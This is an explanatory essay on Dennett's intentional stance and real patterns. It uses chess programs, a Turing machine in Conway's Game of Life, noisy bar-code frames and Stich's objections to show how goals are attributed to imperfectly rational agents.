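# Attributing goals to imperfectly rational agents: how errors, limited play and noise affect prediction

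## What does it mean to predict a system by treating it as a chess player?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent. The observer attributes beliefs and goals to the system, then works out what a reasonable agent with those beliefs and goals would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method at the start of the 1970s, and chess was his usual example. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits or code can still guess many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

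Predicting a computer's moves by treating it as a chess player depends on the computer working and playing well. But chess programs make bad moves, people make more of them, and machines break. If attributing goals is justified because it predicts behaviour, as Dennett held, then we need to explain how it still predicts the behaviour of agents that make mistakes, as all known agents do.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

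In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, or "stances", that an opponent could use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

The physical stance is the most laborious. The observer starts from the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This works in principle, but the machine has far too many relevant variables for it to be practical. People therefore mostly keep the physical stance for cases where one obvious physical fact settles the matter, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

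An observer taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part does its job. Someone who has the chess program can work out its reply to any move by following its instructions. The parts may be as large as a strategy-generator or as small as a transistor, as long as the observer predicts from what each part is for. Most people deal with most machines this way. A typist in 1971 expected a bell near the end of the line without knowing how the bell worked. Design-stance predictions fail when the system malfunctions, meaning that it departs from the way its designers meant it to work. If a transistor burns out, for example, the observer could have foreseen the failure only from the physical stance.

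Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex to predict from the physical stance or the design stance, since even their designers could no longer follow the program through to a move. An opponent could still predict the machine's move by asking what a good player would do in its position. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as its designers intended, but it also assumes that the design is good, so that the machine will pick the most rational move.

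"Rational" here means only best suited to a goal, or to a weighted set of goals such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, within constraints such as the rules and the starting position. The observer then asks what it would be most rational for the computer to do, given its goals, its constraints and its information about the current situation, including any misinformation.

The prediction depends on the information the computer has, even when that information is wrong. If the computer's record of the board has a bishop on the wrong square, the observer should predict the move that would be best with the bishop there, even if it is a bad move on the real board. Dennett made the same point with a person who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If this person is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, the observer should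 predict that they will press the button under the line that looks longer. The information can also be about the opponent. Dennett's prediction of the computer's reply might depend on whether the computer had the information that he couldn't see four moves ahead, or that he had a weakness for exchanges between knights and bishops.

The rationality assumption is the premise that a system does what is best for its goals, given its information. Philosophers dispute whether attributing goals requires this assumption. Even if it is granted, predictions of a chess computer's moves are unreliable. The observer may not know what information the computer has, several moves may be equally good, or the computer may be the stronger player and find a move that the observer cannot. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of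 the legal moves in chess, which leaves three candidates in a position with thirty legal moves.

When the stances give conflicting predictions, the physical stance is more reliable than the design stance, which is more reliable than the intentional stance. But the more reliable prediction requires a calculation that is usually too laborious to carry out and applies only to that particular machine. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

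Dennett did not much care whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires. An observer who prefers to speak of stored information and goal-specifications does the same calculation and predicts the same move. On this view, "it wants to win" means that an observer can successfully predict the machine by treating it as wanting to win. This leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

### A chess player in the Game of Life

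The computer of 1971 had a physics too complicated for anyone to follow. In *Real Patterns* Dennett moved the example to a world with a physics that a child can learn in a minute, the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented and *Scientific American* made famous in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together, tick by tick, depending on their neighbours. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. One rule governs everything:

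- A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick.
- A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is.
- In every other case the cell will be off.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on, with no others on nearby. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on, and the row becomes a column. At the next tick the column turns back into a row. Because the grid has no hidden parts and no chance events, anyone who applies the rule can predict any configuration without error, for any number of ticks. The physical stance is hopeless for the real chess computer, but here it is slow and always accurate.

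Some configurations appear to move. A glider consists of five cells that are on, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves don't move. *The Existence of Software* compares the effect to a pattern of light travelling across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay put. Treating the glider as a moving object still makes prediction much easier. An observer who uses only the rule to find where a glider will be after 400 ticks has to check a patch of 25 cells 400 times, which takes ten thousand small calculations. An observer who knows about gliders divides 400 by four and shifts the shape a hundred cells along the diagonal.

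The second forecast, unlike the rule, has a condition, since the glider will be there only if nothing gets in its way. One possible obstacle is an eater, a stationary pattern that can destroy an arriving glider within four ticks and then recover its own shape. Dennett placed talk of gliders and eaters at the design level, where generalisations hold "usually", because debris from earlier collisions can ruin any of these objects.

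An engineer can build a computer from such parts. A pattern called the Gosper gun emits a glider every thirty ticks, and the engineer can count a glider in its expected place as a 1 and a gap as a 0. Suppose a full stream from a gun crosses an incoming stream at right angles, timed so that gliders that meet destroy each other. The gun's gliders get through only where the incoming stream has gaps, so the output is the incoming message with its 1s and 0s swapped, which makes the crossing a NOT gate. In *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, Rendell (2014) recounts how Conway used such gates in a proof, published in 1982, that the grid can house a computer with unlimited memory.

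The computer in Dennett's example is a universal Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 as a model of computation, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table that uses the current symbol and the machine's internal state to determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, automata with suitable rules can emulate a universal machine and so, if Turing's thesis about computation is right, compute anything computable. Chess programs are computations, so the Life grid can play chess.

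When Dennett wrote, this machine had been proved possible but not built. Paul Rendell, a computer scientist at the University of the West of England, later built a small Turing machine, finished in 2000, and a universal one, finished in 2010. He demonstrated them by doubling strings and multiplying numbers, and the chess player remains a thought experiment. But Rendell's machines help show what Dennett meant by an interpretation scheme, the rule that fixes which configurations count as which symbols, positions or moves.

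Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a tape made of compartments, each with room for three gliders that shuttle between its walls. Each of the three places can be full or empty, which gives eight combinations, enough for the eight symbols in the universal machine's alphabet. The machine's table of instructions uses a different code. Each instruction travels as a row of up to eight spaceships, another kind of moving pattern, and a missing spaceship counts as a 1. The first place in the row gives the direction to move the head, the next three give the symbol to write, and the last four give the next internal state. Conway's rule contains nothing about directions or symbols, but an observer who knows the scheme can follow the machine by its table instead of tracking spaceships.

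Describing the chess player requires another level, at which some strings of symbols count as board positions and others as moves. At this level, which may be called the interpreted level, an observer can describe the grid in terms such as "it took the rook". Dennett imagines the machine playing against itself. The observer translates the gliders into symbols and the symbols into a position, then ignores the gliders and symbols and looks for White's best move. If that move is rook takes queen, the observer translates it back into symbols, and those symbols into the stream of gliders that should emerge. The result is a prediction about dots on a grid, which someone who had never heard of chess could check.

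How much work this saves depends on the machine. A Turing machine that doubles a string of three symbols needs 29 steps. When Rendell's universal machine imitates it, those steps take 6,113 cycles, which take 115,902,480 ticks on a grid of 12,690 by 12,652 cells. Someone who applied Conway's rule to every cell at every tick would do more than 18 quadrillion small calculations to learn what an observer of the doubling machine learns in 29 steps. Multiplying four by four takes 443 steps, 57,108 cycles and just over 1.7 billion ticks. A person who knows that the machine multiplies can predict the answer, sixteen, without following even the 443 steps.

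Predicting a chess program this way is like that final shortcut, because the observer relies on what the program is for and ignores how it chooses its moves. But it is riskier, because multiplication has one right answer, which the observer can be sure of, while a chess position may have several good moves or a best move that nobody at the board can find.

Dennett guessed that predicting the chess player cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, whereas one could work out White's likely move in one's head. Judged by Rendell's machine, he greatly overestimated the number of cells and greatly underestimated the number of ticks. The field for the string doubler has only about 160 million cells, but a single cycle of the universal machine takes 18,960 ticks. A few hundred thousand ticks would therefore cover perhaps a couple of dozen cycles,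 too few for any chess program to get far.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of the higher levels. Software can exploit regularities in the grid without any information about what the pattern computes. Rendell ran the doubling example on a laptop in twenty seconds with Hashlife, an algorithm that reuses its results for recurring blocks of cells. The comparisons also leave out the work of finding the scheme. The dots would mean nothing to an observer who did not suspect that a chess-playing pattern could exist, and Dennett likened this position to that of a cryptographer facing a new cipher. Once someone has found the scheme, however, anyone who learns it gets the saving, and Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real depends on savings in description of this sort.

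### A bad move and a broken machine

The prediction that the rook will take the queen can fail for two reasons. The chess program may be, in Dennett's words, "far from perfectly rational", or debris may drift into the machine and break it before the game is over. Dennett put the second risk "at a different level" from the first, and the two should be treated separately.

A program that looks only three moves ahead may miss the point of the capture and push a pawn instead. The gliders, eaters and tape still work as designed, and the output is a legal but poor move. The observer's forecast is wrong, but the chess description still fits what happens on the grid. This is bounded play, which is directed at winning but limited in search, knowledge, memory or care.

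While the machine is working on the same position, a stray glider left over from an earlier collision could hit an eater in its control unit and destroy it. Gliders that the eater would have absorbed would then run on into the neighbouring parts, and the final output would match no symbol in the scheme. The machine would have broken down before the program finished choosing a move, so the output would not count as a bad move.

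Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" distinguishes two ways these predictions can fail. Malfunctions can defeat predictions made from the design stance, and "design weaknesses and lapses" can defeat those made from the intentional stance. A forecast of a chess program's moves is open to both kinds of failure, because the intentional stance also assumes that everything works as designed. A programmer would need to improve a program that keeps missing captures, whereas broken hardware would need repair.

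Both surprises are noise at the level of chess, but neither is random on the grid. The stray glider, the eater it destroyed and the symbols that spelled out the pawn move all followed Conway's rule at every tick, so someone who had worked through the cells could have predicted either event. Noise in this sense is whatever a given description leaves unpredicted, so the same event can be noise for one observer and predictable for another. The pawn move surprises an observer who asks what a good player would do, but not one who follows the program instruction by instruction, since the instructions lead to that move. The stray glider surprises both observers, because they would have had to keep track of the debris to predict it.

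## How can a pattern be real if predictions from it often fail?

An observer who expects the chess player to make good moves must treat every poor move as noise. If the player makes many poor moves, most of the observer's predictions may fail, and "it is trying to win" may no longer seem to describe anything. Dennett approached this problem with a much simpler example, six printed rectangles of black and white dots.

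### Bar code under noise

Each rectangle, or "frame", has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, Dennett's program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making five black squares separated by white ones. He named this pattern "bar code". The program also gave some dots the wrong colour at random, and the share of wrong dots differed between frames. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) recreates the frames with 1 percent noise in frame D and 50 percent in frame F. Frames A and C have 25 percent, so about 225 of the 900 dots in each are wrong, but the bars are still easy to see. Frame F looks like static, although the same program printed it.

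Dennett used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to decide whether bar code is really there in a frame. The crudest description of a frame is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot and takes 900 bits, one per dot. A series of dots is random if no exact description of it is shorter than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, the series has a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

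A pattern may therefore be real even if nobody can see it. If someone divided frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a hexadecimal digit, the pattern of bars would still be there, but a reader could hardly tell the digits from a random series. What people notice also depends on what they know. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard.

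The criterion would be empty if the sender could name the six frames A to F and transmit a single letter. Dennett ruled this out by requiring a description to belong to a system that can describe any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of this size, so a system with a name for each would need names up to 900 bits long.

### What the exceptions cost

An exact description of a noisy frame must include both the pattern and its exceptions. For frame D, Dennett imagined briefly stating the bar code pattern, then listing the numbers of the dots that break it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900 bits, or about 9.8. Frame D has nine exceptions, so the list takes about 88 bits, roughly a tenth of the 900-bit bit map.

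But such a list soon gets too long. Listing 92 exceptions, about 10 percent of the dots, takes 903 bits, more than the bit map. At 25 percent, the list takes 2,208 bits. If no better code existed, frames A and C would have no pattern by Dennett's criterion, even though the bars are clearly visible.

The list wastes bits because it puts the exceptions in an order that carries no information. Nine exceptions can be listed in 362,880 different orders, all describing the same frame, so specifying one order wastes about 18 bits. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, describe a code that avoids this. The sender first specifies a set of possibilities of which the actual data are a typical member, then gives the position of the data in a numbered list of that set. For frame D, the set would contain every frame that differs from bar code in exactly nine dots. Picking out one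 of them takes about 70 bits instead of 88.

A formula gives a close estimate for any noise rate. If e is the share of wrong dots, the exceptions in a 900-dot frame take about 900 × H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per dot that it takes to say whether the dot is an exception. H(e) is zero when there is no noise and reaches its maximum, one bit per dot, at 50 percent.

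| Noise rate | Exceptions | Bits to name each by position | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (frame D) | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% (frames A and C) | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% (frame F) | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

Dennett said only that the description should be "suitably encoded", but its length depends heavily on the encoding. He expected the descriptions to lengthen in proportion to the number of exceptions. With an efficient code they lengthen more slowly. Frame A has 25 times as many exceptions as frame D, but encoding them takes only ten times as many bits. He also said that describing frame F as bar code with exceptions would tend to take trivially more bits than the bit map. This is true of the efficient code, which uses 900 bits for the exceptions and a few more for the pattern, but naming the 450 exceptions one by one would take almost five times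 as many bits as the bit map.

These figures don't include the bits needed to describe bar code itself. If that description took 50 bits, the saving would vanish at about 36 percent noise instead of 50 percent, though those 50 bits would matter less in a longer strip of the same pattern. Image files also become gradually less compressible as noise increases. In a figure by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, which the website Geometry Matters reproduces, six increasingly noisy images take up 65 kilobytes each uncompressed, and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes compressed.

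An error rate of 50 percent destroys the bar code pattern, but only because each dot has two possible colours. When a chess player has thirty legal moves, a prediction that is right half the time is far better than chance. Without any pattern, it takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, to record which move the player made. Suppose an observer always predicts the best move and is right half the time, with the player's other moves spread evenly over the remaining 29. One bit then records whether the prediction was right, and when it was wrong, another 4.9 bits record the actual move. The average is about 3.4 bits per move, a saving of 30 percent, so by Dennett's criterion the observer has found a real pattern despite being wrong about half the moves.

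### Listing the noise, stating its rate or ignoring it

People often don't need an exact copy. Dennett described three attitudes an observer can take to the noise in frame A. Someone who needs the frame dot for dot has to list the exceptions, which takes 730 bits. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not which dots are wrong, can describe it as bar code with 25 percent noise. Frames A and C have the same pattern under that description, although a careful look shows that they differ. Someone who doesn't mind the noise can call the frame bar code.

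Only the full list satisfies the criterion as Dennett stated it, because the shorter descriptions are summaries that don't reproduce the frame. The right summary depends on its use. Sometimes people want to remove the noise, as a copy editor does with spelling mistakes. Dennett illustrated this with a sentence full of wrong vowels, so he needed his copy editor to leave the mistakes in, but he didn't care which mistakes they were.

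Someone recording a chess game must write down every move, including the blunders. An opponent planning a reply may assume that the player will make the best move. But anyone deciding how much to rely on a prediction needs an expected error rate, the share of wrong predictions they allow for in advance.

### Two bettors who both get rich

Dennett used a story about two bettors, Jones and Brown, to explain how an expected error rate is useful. They bet on the next dot in a series, and Jones bets that it will fit the bar code pattern. If he is wrong 25 percent of the time, then at even odds he wins a pound on three bets out of four and loses a pound on the other, an average profit of 50 pence per bet. If he ignored the noise and treated the pattern as certain, he might stake ten pounds to win one. Over four such bets, he would win three pounds and lose ten. With his error rate, Jones breaks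 even when he stakes three pounds to win one, so he should turn down any worse odds.

Brown finds some order in the dots that Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern is more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 percent of the time and makes 90 pence per bet at even odds. He tells Jones that bar code is a mere appearance and that his own pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work hard for each prediction, and that bar code can hardly be an illusion if it is making Jones rich. Jones may even earn more than Brown. If he can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, he makes a pound while Brown makes 90 pence.

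Both men profit because they predict the dots better than chance, which is enough when the bets are at even odds. Jones's winnings aren't luck just because Brown also succeeds. In chess, Jones would be an observer who always predicts the best move, and Brown would be one who has studied which moves this player tends to miss. Both could predict well even if they disagreed about which moves were errors.

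One way to compare such patterns is to add up everything that each description has to contain. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, does this with "total description length", the length of a model plus the length of the data given that model. He takes the 16-bit string 0110111001101110 and compares three models of it:

- Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
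- Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits to state and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
- Copying out the string takes 16 bits and gets nothing wrong, for a total of 16.

The repeated block of eight therefore gives the shortest description of the three. But Gładziejewski keeps the example simple by counting only one bit per error, which leaves out the bits needed to specify where the errors are. With an efficient code for those positions, the two repeating models are almost the same length, at about 15 bits each. When two patterns are this close, the way an observer counts errors can determine which one looks better.

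By the same method, Brown's exceptions over 900 dots would take about 258 bits and Jones's about 730. Brown's total is therefore shorter as long as his pattern takes fewer than 472 more bits to state than Jones's. But a short description can be slow to use. As Gładziejewski points out, the best choice for an agent also depends on how much detail it can do without, how accurate its predictions must be and how much computation they take. Dennett also considered how dangerous mistakes would be. He thought evolution and culture had settled most of these trade-offs for people by shaping their senses and their everyday ideas about objects and minds.

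Scientists make the same trade-off when they use simplified models. Engineers mostly calculate with Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists often treat buyers and sellers as perfectly rational and perfectly informed. McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) gives the example of sea level. The sea's surface can be described as an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. This description is very short but leaves large errors. For instance, it misses that the sea around Iceland is 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Oceanographers can include such regional differences, but each one makes the description longer.

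### Where the noise comes from

The dots in the bar-code frames follow an exact rule, and noise then disrupts the resulting pattern. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, held that beliefs are formulae written in the brain in a "language of thought". As Dennett reconstructs his view, Fodor explained the noise in human behaviour in much the same way. On this account, a hidden process in the head contains the pure pattern, and slips in performance, mistakes of observation and other disturbances partly obscure it. For Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern that people dimly see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, in the structures of the brain.

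Dennett thought that the order in behaviour could also arise without any exact process behind it, and he made a second set of frames to show this. In these he scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, so that each row faded from black to white and back. A program then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above the other, and gave all three the colour of the majority. In a column where 80 percent of the dots are black, three random dots have a black majority about 90 percent of the time, so the column tends to get blacker, and mostly white columns get whiter in the same way. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appear, although the program has no rule for producing ten black dots followed by ten white.

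Brons makes a similar distinction with sound. Interference can spoil a signal that was once pure, but hiss is part of a recording from the start, so a pure version never existed. On his reading, Dennett's argument depends on noise like hiss, even though Dennett made the bar-code frames by spoiling a clean pattern. With belief, the noisy behaviour comes first and the tidy pattern is an idealisation of it.

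Dennett argued that many small causes add up to something close to rational behaviour because of selection. A designer would build in a good rule of thought, so systems that improve themselves can be expected to arrive at it too. They can follow the rule without containing a statement of it, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. The philosopher Paul Churchland offered an explanation for why beliefs seem so definite. People describe a complicated brain state in separate, distinct words, which make it look sharper than it is.

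Fodor's account explains a missed winning capture differently from Dennett and Churchland's. If Fodor is right, the player has a sound process for choosing good moves, and something interfered with it, perhaps a misread board or a slip of the hand. The observer can then ask what interfered and what the player would have done without the interference. According to Dennett and Churchland, the same processes may produce both the good moves and the bad ones. The player may never have chosen the capture, and removing every disturbance would not make it a perfect player.

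The chess program that looks only three moves ahead fits each account in part. It stores positions and moves as explicit symbols, much as in Fodor's theory. But when it misses a capture, it does so because its short search never found the move, not because a disturbance kept it from playing that move. If its choices involve no chance, it will repeat the mistake whenever it is given the same position with the same settings.

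In principle, the errors might help distinguish the accounts. The edges in the bar-code frames almost always fall at exact multiples of ten dots, while majority voting leaves more of them a dot too early or too late. Similarly, slips of the hand should occur in easy positions as well as hard ones, while a player who only approximates good play should go wrong mostly when the choice is close. This would be weak evidence, though, because a disturbance to the player's judgement, rather than its hand, would also cause errors mostly in close decisions. Dennett thought an observer could reasonably ignore such differences and use the simplest description, even with good evidence about which process was operating.

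Churchland agreed with Dennett about the source of the pattern, but he expected neuroscience to find one so much better that people would stop using beliefs and desires to predict behavior, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett accepted that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict more of what now counts as noise. But anyone who used it would be in Brown's position or worse, making fewer errors but doing far more work for each prediction. If the account were hardly shorter than a list of everything the brain does, most people would have little reason to switch.

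### Is a shorter description enough?

Counting a pattern as real whenever it gives a short description of the data may make the test too easy to pass. McAllister argues that economy of description is a poor guide to what is in the world. Suppose that some cause leaves a pattern in a set of data, and that this pattern gives the shortest description of them. If everything else that affects the data changed in the right way, a different pattern, one that corresponds to nothing in the world, would give the shortest description, even with the same cause still at work. For example, if the bar-code printer were still running but interference happened to turn most of its output into horizontal stripes, the stripes would give the shortest description.

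The argument shows that the shortest description need not identify the cause. But Dennett didn't claim that it would, and his second set of frames shows bars that no bar-code rule produced. By his criterion, the stripes would be a real pattern in the new data, and so would bar code if it still shortened the description.

McAllister also objects to using successful prediction as the test. Any pattern fits any data if the observer allows for enough noise, so a line between real and unreal patterns would have to rest on an arbitrary noise level. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. This conclusion is too strong for the dot frames. An arrangement of dots chosen at random will agree with frame A in only about half of its 900 places. Listing the exceptions would take about 900 bits, and someone who used that arrangement to bet at even odds would make no money on average. The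 line between chance and better than chance doesn't depend on how much noise an observer allows. Most candidate patterns do no better than chance, though many still do, and an observer can divide the same data into pattern and noise in more than one way.

A pattern can also pass the test too easily if the interpretation it requires is too complex. In 2021 the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a postdoctoral fellow, reported on his proposal that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. The institute's example is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner to warn colleagues about reading too much into such data. They found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. An observer of the chess-playing grid could make a similar mistake by revising the interpretation scheme after every surprise, so that whatever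 the grid produced counted as a good move. These revisions would eliminate every exception, but the scheme wouldn't help predict the next move.

Several of these worries concern patterns that someone fits to data they already have, but a bettor has to predict the next dot before it appears. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, therefore holds that a pattern's reality depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. He calls this "Dennett's Criterion" in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024). His example is a fluid in a sealed box. The most detailed description of the contents mentions only atoms, but many of their large-scale features are impossible in practice to calculate without the theory of fluids, and Wallace considers this enough to make the fluid real. Dennett used the same standard against astrology, which also finds elaborate patterns in events,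 remarking that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

Successful prediction shows that some pattern is present, but not which one. Suñé and Martínez therefore count a pattern as real only if leaving it out would lose information about the data. Suppose an observer predicts a program's moves well by assuming that it wants to win, but the rule "it captures whenever it can" predicts the same moves equally well. The goal then adds nothing to the simpler rule. To show that the goal does add something, the observer would need to find a position in which capturing loses the game and correctly predict in advance that the program would not capture.

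## Does attributing goals require assuming that the system is rational?

Suppose an observer predicts that a chess program won't make a capture that loses the game, because its goal is to win. The observer must also be assuming that the program will work out where the capture leads and act on the result. Dennett thought that anyone who attributes beliefs and goals to a system must assume that it is rational in this way. The American philosopher Stephen Stich replied that people easily attribute beliefs and goals to irrational agents every day.

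### Ruling out the stupid move

In "Intentional Systems", Dennett argues that attributing beliefs to a system doesn't help an observer predict what it will do unless the observer also assumes that the system believes what follows from them. Without that assumption, the observer can't rule out any action, because the system might do something "utterly stupid" in spite of its beliefs.

His example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right. Everyone expects the mouse to go right. To predict this, an observer attributes to the mouse the belief that there is a cat on the left, and the belief that if there is a cat on the left, the mouse had better not go left. The prediction follows only if the observer also expects the mouse to combine these beliefs by modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B".

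The observer can make the same prediction without assuming that the mouse thinks about logic, by crediting it with a rule that leads straight from seeing the cat to staying away. But the mouse needs some rules. If it had only beliefs, it would need another belief about how to use them, then another about how to use that one, and so on without end.

Observers also need the assumption of rationality to work out which beliefs and goals a system has. If a man stands under a tree, this suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry and believes that the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Without some restriction, an observer could even say that the man wants to get wet, believes that walking into the rain would do it, and irrationally stays where he is. Dennett dealt with this by assuming that people generally have the beliefs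 and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

Dennett didn't think that any actual system was perfectly rational. A perfectly rational system would believe every truth of logic, and no animal or machine does. If a creature followed modus ponens on some subjects but not on others, an observer could replace the general rule with a separate rule for each subject where the creature did make the inference. But each correction makes prediction more cumbersome, and after enough of them the observer is predicting from how the creature works and has moved to the design stance.

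Dennett also allowed for some wrong answers. He was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, which allows for an error rate of up to ten percent. But he supposed that the exceptions would mishear the question, be uncooperative or make a slip of the tongue, and didn't mention that any of them might miscalculate.

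### What to change after a failed prediction

When a prediction fails, Dennett said, people reconsider what information the other person had, or how much that person cared about different goals, before they doubt the person's rationality as a whole. Perhaps the other person didn't hear, or doesn't know English. Dennett didn't say which they reconsider first, information or goals. If the person is still unpredictable, people may give up the intentional stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who manages a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant uses this pattern instead of reasoning with the patient.

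Suppose an observer expects a player to take an undefended queen, and the player pushes a pawn instead. The player may not have seen that the queen was undefended, or may have seen it but wanted something other than a quick win, such as a longer game with a child. An observer who follows Dennett would rule out both explanations before concluding that the player saw the queen, wanted to win and reasoned badly.

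These explanations predict different behaviour. A player who overlooked the queen should take it as soon as someone points it out, while a player who is being kind to a child should still leave it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner suspected that all explanations in terms of beliefs and desires were empty because they were too easy to fit to the data. Testing their predictions in this way answers his objection. Without such tests, inventing a new belief or goal after every surprise would be as useless as revising the interpretation scheme each time.

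### The wrong change and the forgotten asteroid

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argued that people often don't revise their views in this order. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich first assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, which is the explanation Dennett leaves until last. He doesn't suppose that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat a customer out of two cents.

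Another of his cases is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. The computer may have been down, and he may have made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or he may have known that a nearby asteroid was pulling on the craft but forgotten to include it in his calculation. Both explanations make sense, but a theory of ideally rational agents can't describe the forgetful astronaut, because he didn't act on what followed from his beliefs.

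Experiments have found mistakes of this sort in large numbers of people. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes the selection task, which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied. In one version, people see four cards, each with one half covered, and decide which covered halves they need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, because only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five got it right. Most of the others chose only the card with a circle on the left, or that card and the one with a circle on the right.

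Some people kept to their answer after uncovering the two correct cards. They agreed that the second card showed the rule was false, but insisted that they had only needed to see the first. Stich saw no sign that they had misunderstood the task. People did much better when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, and in one experiment 22 out of 24 chose correctly. The people in these experiments were therefore rather like the creature Dennett had imagined, which follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not on others. Yet the experimenters could easily say what these people believed and were trying to do.

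Stich raised a similar problem about goals. Dennett's rough rule was that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the means of satisfying them. But Stich imagined a man called Brown who collects spiders. The spiders are worth nothing, and Brown doesn't find them pretty. He also dislikes hot weather, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a species he lacks. It would be odd to say Brown ought to want this spider.

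Brown is a problem for Dennett's rule about which goals to attribute, but not for the assumption that agents act sensibly on the goals they have. Someone who knows about his hobby can predict the trip to Nevada only by assuming that he will look for the spider where it lives. This difference is easy to miss in chess, because the rules already specify the player's goal.

### Oscar and Otto

Stich's two factory workers show that people excuse some failures of logic and can hardly make sense of others. Oscar is an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies at the inquiry that Oscar's data logically implied a certain equation, which every competent safety engineer recognises as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known that the data implied it, because the proof depends on a theorem discovered six months after the accident.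 Oscar didn't believe something that followed from his beliefs, but he has a good excuse.

Otto has an easier job. He has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this. The inquiry would suspect that he was asleep, hadn't learned the list or had some hidden motive.

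Otto's case therefore fits Dennett's order of revision, unlike Oscar's. Stich thinks this is because people compare others with themselves rather than with an ideal reasoner. They can imagine missing an unproved theorem or getting a sum wrong, so they accept such errors without looking for hidden beliefs or motives. But they can't imagine seeing the light, knowing what it means and doing nothing. If someone made enough errors of this second kind, people would hesitate to say what he believed at all.

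Another explanation fits the two cases equally well. Oscar's inference was extremely hard and Otto's took a single step, so people may expect others to get easy inferences right. The two explanations lead to mostly the same predictions about humans, since people find roughly the same things easy. They lead to different predictions about a machine that can check a million chess positions but can't recognise a trapped piece that a child would notice.

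### The hard line and the soft line

Stich found two responses to such cases in Dennett's work. One, which he called the hard line, keeps the ideal of rationality as it is and treats ordinary descriptions of irrational people as mistaken. If someone's statements contradict each other, an observer can insist that the person can't mean them, or can take them at face value and attribute contradictory beliefs. Dennett thought neither description was stable. In a 1980 reply, he added that all the evidence for one was also the best sort of evidence against the other.

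Stich answered that this is true only if "belief" means the belief of an ideally rational system. In the ordinary sense of the word, we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The hard line would also make the psychology of reasoning incoherent, because that field studies how people draw wrong conclusions from particular beliefs.

The soft line allows for imperfect systems. An observer starts with the theory of an ideal agent, builds variations with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and checks which one best predicts a particular person or species. In 1971, Dennett had discussed a version in which each system reliably makes its own set of inferences. The set can't contain every valid inference, because no real system is perfect, and it can't be empty, because then the system would have no beliefs. But he doubted that anyone could justify choosing a particular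 set between these extremes.

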